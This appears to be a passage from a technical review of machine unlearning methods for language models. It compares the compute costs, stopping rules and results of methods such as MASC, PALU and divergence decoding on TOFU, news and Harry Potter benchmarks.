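Reading takes about 73 times as many hours as computing in both rows, because both grow in proportion to the amount of text. A larger model narrows the gap, since it needs more computing but no more reading. The hours would be equal at about 500 billion weights. Even then, a developer would probably find it easier to rent more processors than to find and train 80 readers.

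If people must check every token, the time they take to read is the first limit, but often they don't have to. A publisher who wants a set of articles removed can name them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred refusals can change how a model responds to requests nobody has labelled. For a narrow subject, a small random sample of the forget set (the data to be removed) may work about as well as all of it. Models can also label claims for a few cents each while people check a sample.

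None of these shortcuts works well for a long list of unrelated false statements when a labelling mistake would be serious.

### Trial runs, tests and new models

The 2.2 hours cover one successful run, but a developer usually needs many attempts to find good settings. Yüce and colleagues made fifty runs for each method. Fifty runs of the example would take about 112 processor-hours, which is still less than the time needed to read the text once.

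Choosing when to stop training adds work. Keeping a full copy of a 7-billion-weight model after each of ten training passes would take about 140 gigabytes, and someone needs suitable questions to compare the copies.

Developers often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. This can undo unlearning, so the compressed model needs to be tested again. Di Gennaro and colleagues compressed unlearned models to four bits per weight. Unlearning with SimNPO had reduced the score for copying the Harry Potter books to zero, but compression raised it to 71. A compressed model that had never unlearned the books scored 94.

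Developers must repeat most of this work for each new model. They can reuse labels for harmful requests, but not labels that record which questions the previous model could answer correctly.

Finding the text to unlearn can also take far more computation than unlearning it. GRACE, the gradient-matching method from Bushipaka and colleagues, selects both the forget set and the coherence data. To select the coherence data, it removes the part of each text's gradient that points in the forget direction, then uses what remains to pick representative texts.

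Calculating a text's full gradient takes about as much computing as training on it once. Doing this for a trillion tokens of training data, on a model with 7 billion weights, would take about 29,000 processor-hours, or about 13,000 times as long as the example run. A quick word search could narrow the candidates first, but it might miss relevant text that uses different words.

### Training on fewer tokens

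*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* presents PALU, which saves computing by training the model to forget only the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase. If the model cannot begin a name, it is unlikely to finish it. At each of these positions, PALU changes only the 5,000 highest token scores, pulling them towards a common value so that no candidate stands out. Using more tokens or scores brought almost no further benefit, but changing only the highest score destroyed the model's utility.

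On the task of forgetting 5% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, PALU's forgetting levelled off by the fifth pass, while NPO needed nearly twice as many passes. Most of the saving in computation probably comes from these shorter runs, because the model still processes each whole answer, and the layer that produces the token scores holds only about 2% of the weights in Llama 2 7B. PALU also relies on another language model to mark the sensitive phrases.

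### Stopping when the forgotten token loses its lead

Di Gennaro and colleagues save time by ending the training automatically. Their method, margin self-correction (MASC), compares the actual next token in the forget text with the most likely alternatives:

share = p(actual token) / (p(actual token) + total probability of the alternatives)

On TOFU, MASC uses ten alternatives to a token and trains the model to bring the token's share of their combined probability below 0.7. If "treasurer" has a probability of 0.6 and the ten alternatives have 0.2 between them, its share is 0.75 and training pushes it down. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the share is 0.625 and the forget loss doesn't push it down further. A KL penalty on the coherence data keeps other predictions close to the original model's.

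The loss uses the difference between token logits instead of the token's probability, so its gradient stays large even when the model is almost certain of the token, unlike in gradient ascent.

The program periodically checks 8 to 16 other examples from the forget set and stops when the proportion of their tokens above the limit falls to a chosen tolerance. This tolerance was 47.5% for TOFU, 55% for the news articles and 10% for the Harry Potter books. The rule doesn't require separate test questions.

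The stopping rule is related to a bound on the probability that the model recites a whole answer. If an answer has T tokens and at most a fraction α of them still have probabilities above the limit ρ, the probability of recitation is at most ρ raised to the power (1 − α)T, with the exponent rounded up. For a 50-token answer with the TOFU settings, this is 0.7²⁷, or about 1 in 15,000. The bound covers only the exact wording, and an individual answer may not meet the condition because the stopping rule uses an average over several answers.

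The table gives training times in seconds on one H100.

| Method | TOFU | News articles | Harry Potter books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with ordinary training | 907 | 2,518 | 572 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 983 | 4,063 | 2,570 |
| SimNPO | 542 | 1,878 | 2,648 |
| RMU | 305 | 1,076 | 1,478 |
| MASC | 88 | 139 | 65 |

Part of the time saved comes from training a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights. MASC took 141 seconds on TOFU when it changed all the weights. The times for the other methods leave out choosing among saved copies of the model, so those methods would be slower in practice. But MASC's times also leave out the search for its settings, which differed for each dataset.

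MASC worked well on the books. Knowledge of the novels fell from 47.1 to 30.9, almost the same as for a retrained model, while knowledge of the fan encyclopedia fell only from 69.1 to 65.3. On the news articles, knowledge of the removed text fell from 66.5 to 19.4, well below the retrained model's 32.6. Knowledge of the retained articles also fell, from 54.9 to 23.1. The stopping rule could not prevent this second loss because it monitors only the forget text, so a developer would still have to test what else the model had lost.

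The rule's effect also depends on how many alternatives it counts. In a test on TOFU, counting 1,000 alternatives instead of ten stopped training after 74 steps instead of 82, but the model's answers overlapped with the forgotten ones about twice as much. The rule would not have stopped training early with two older methods, SimNPO and gradient ascent plus ordinary training, because the proportion of tokens above the limit hardly changed.

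### Larger models

To test whether unlearning is harder in larger models, Di Gennaro and colleagues taught TOFU to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, then removed 10% of the authors. Before unlearning, the larger models had memorised more. According to the researchers' fitted curves, the score for repeating answers to the original questions doubled over this 14-fold range in size, while the score for answering reworded questions rose by about a third.

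After unlearning with MASC or SimNPO, models of every size retained a similar amount of the material they were meant to forget. Larger models had higher utility, which rose from about 0.40 to 0.60 on the fitted curve for MASC. Some of that difference may reflect the larger models' greater ability before unlearning, since the comparison covers only scores afterwards. The results don't suggest that forgetting gets harder with size, but the largest model tested had 7 billion weights.

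### Steering a model without changing it

Divergence decoding avoids training the large model by using two small models, a forget helper and a retain helper, to correct its predictions. Merchant and Levy first applied it to finance, where researchers want to test a model's predictions about past years without letting it use knowledge of later events.

Two helper models with 4 billion weights each made Gemma 3 27B less likely to name company takeovers it had memorised, and its MMLU score fell only from 77.9% to 77.6%. Another version of the method, which bans the 250 tokens that the forget helper favours most over the other helper, lowered the score to 75.1%.

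Training the helpers is cheap, but both have to run whenever the large model generates a token. Merchant and Levy calculate how many generated tokens, I, it takes before their method uses more computing than gradient ascent without coherence data:

I = 3 × N × E × F / (2 × n) − 3 × E × (F + R) / 2

Here n is the number of weights in each helper, F and R are the numbers of tokens to be removed and kept, and every model trains for E passes. With a 7-billion-weight model, 1.3-billion-weight helpers, 0.8 million forget tokens, 1.6 million coherence tokens and 10 passes, gradient ascent takes less total compute than the helpers after about 29 million generated tokens, or 57,000 answers of 500 tokens. A busy chatbot would soon pass that point, but a researcher running a few thousand tests might never reach it.

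The formula assumes that both methods work equally well, but plain gradient ascent destroyed the model's knowledge of the retained news articles. Including the coherence data and a KL penalty in the cost of fine-tuning moves the break-even point to about 200 million tokens. If the large model had 70 billion weights and the helpers stayed the same, even plain gradient ascent would become cheaper only after about 610 million tokens.

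Tables of three-word sequences can replace the helpers and add almost no computation. They prevented word-for-word copying better than they removed knowledge, and the questions they handled well mostly resembled the original text.

Developers can adjust the strength of the correction after training the helpers, so they can try many values without retraining the helpers. But Merchant and Levy chose the values that brought the results closest to those of a retrained model, which a developer would not normally have. The helpers must also share the large model's vocabulary and answer in a similar format. If a helper would output a stock symbol where the large model would write a company's name, the correction at that point may be little more than noise.

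In *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead train a small classifier to detect prompts about the unwanted subject. When it flags a prompt, the program distorts the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the large model processes them. They tested this on 100 models with up to 236 billion weights and report no additional cost for larger models. As with the sparse autoencoder filter, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier.

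### Faster methods still need the right text

These methods reduce the cost of applying a forget set, but not the cost of choosing one. A poor choice can also do more damage to a model's general performance. In Jha and colleagues' tests of songs and books, training with RMU on the test passages lowered three models' average score on general tests by 5.9 points. Training on passages that a word search had found in later training text lowered it by 20.5 points, while suppressing much less of the requested material.

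The tests of MASC, PALU, UUE and divergence decoding also did not include checks on whether the text to be removed was true. A developer trying to reduce hallucinations would need those checks and might also need to check the answers that replace the removed text. After MASC training, for example, a model gave the number of candidates who had stood for election in Selby and Ainsty as 12, when the correct number was 13. With a large forget set, checking the replacements could take as long as checking the original statements.
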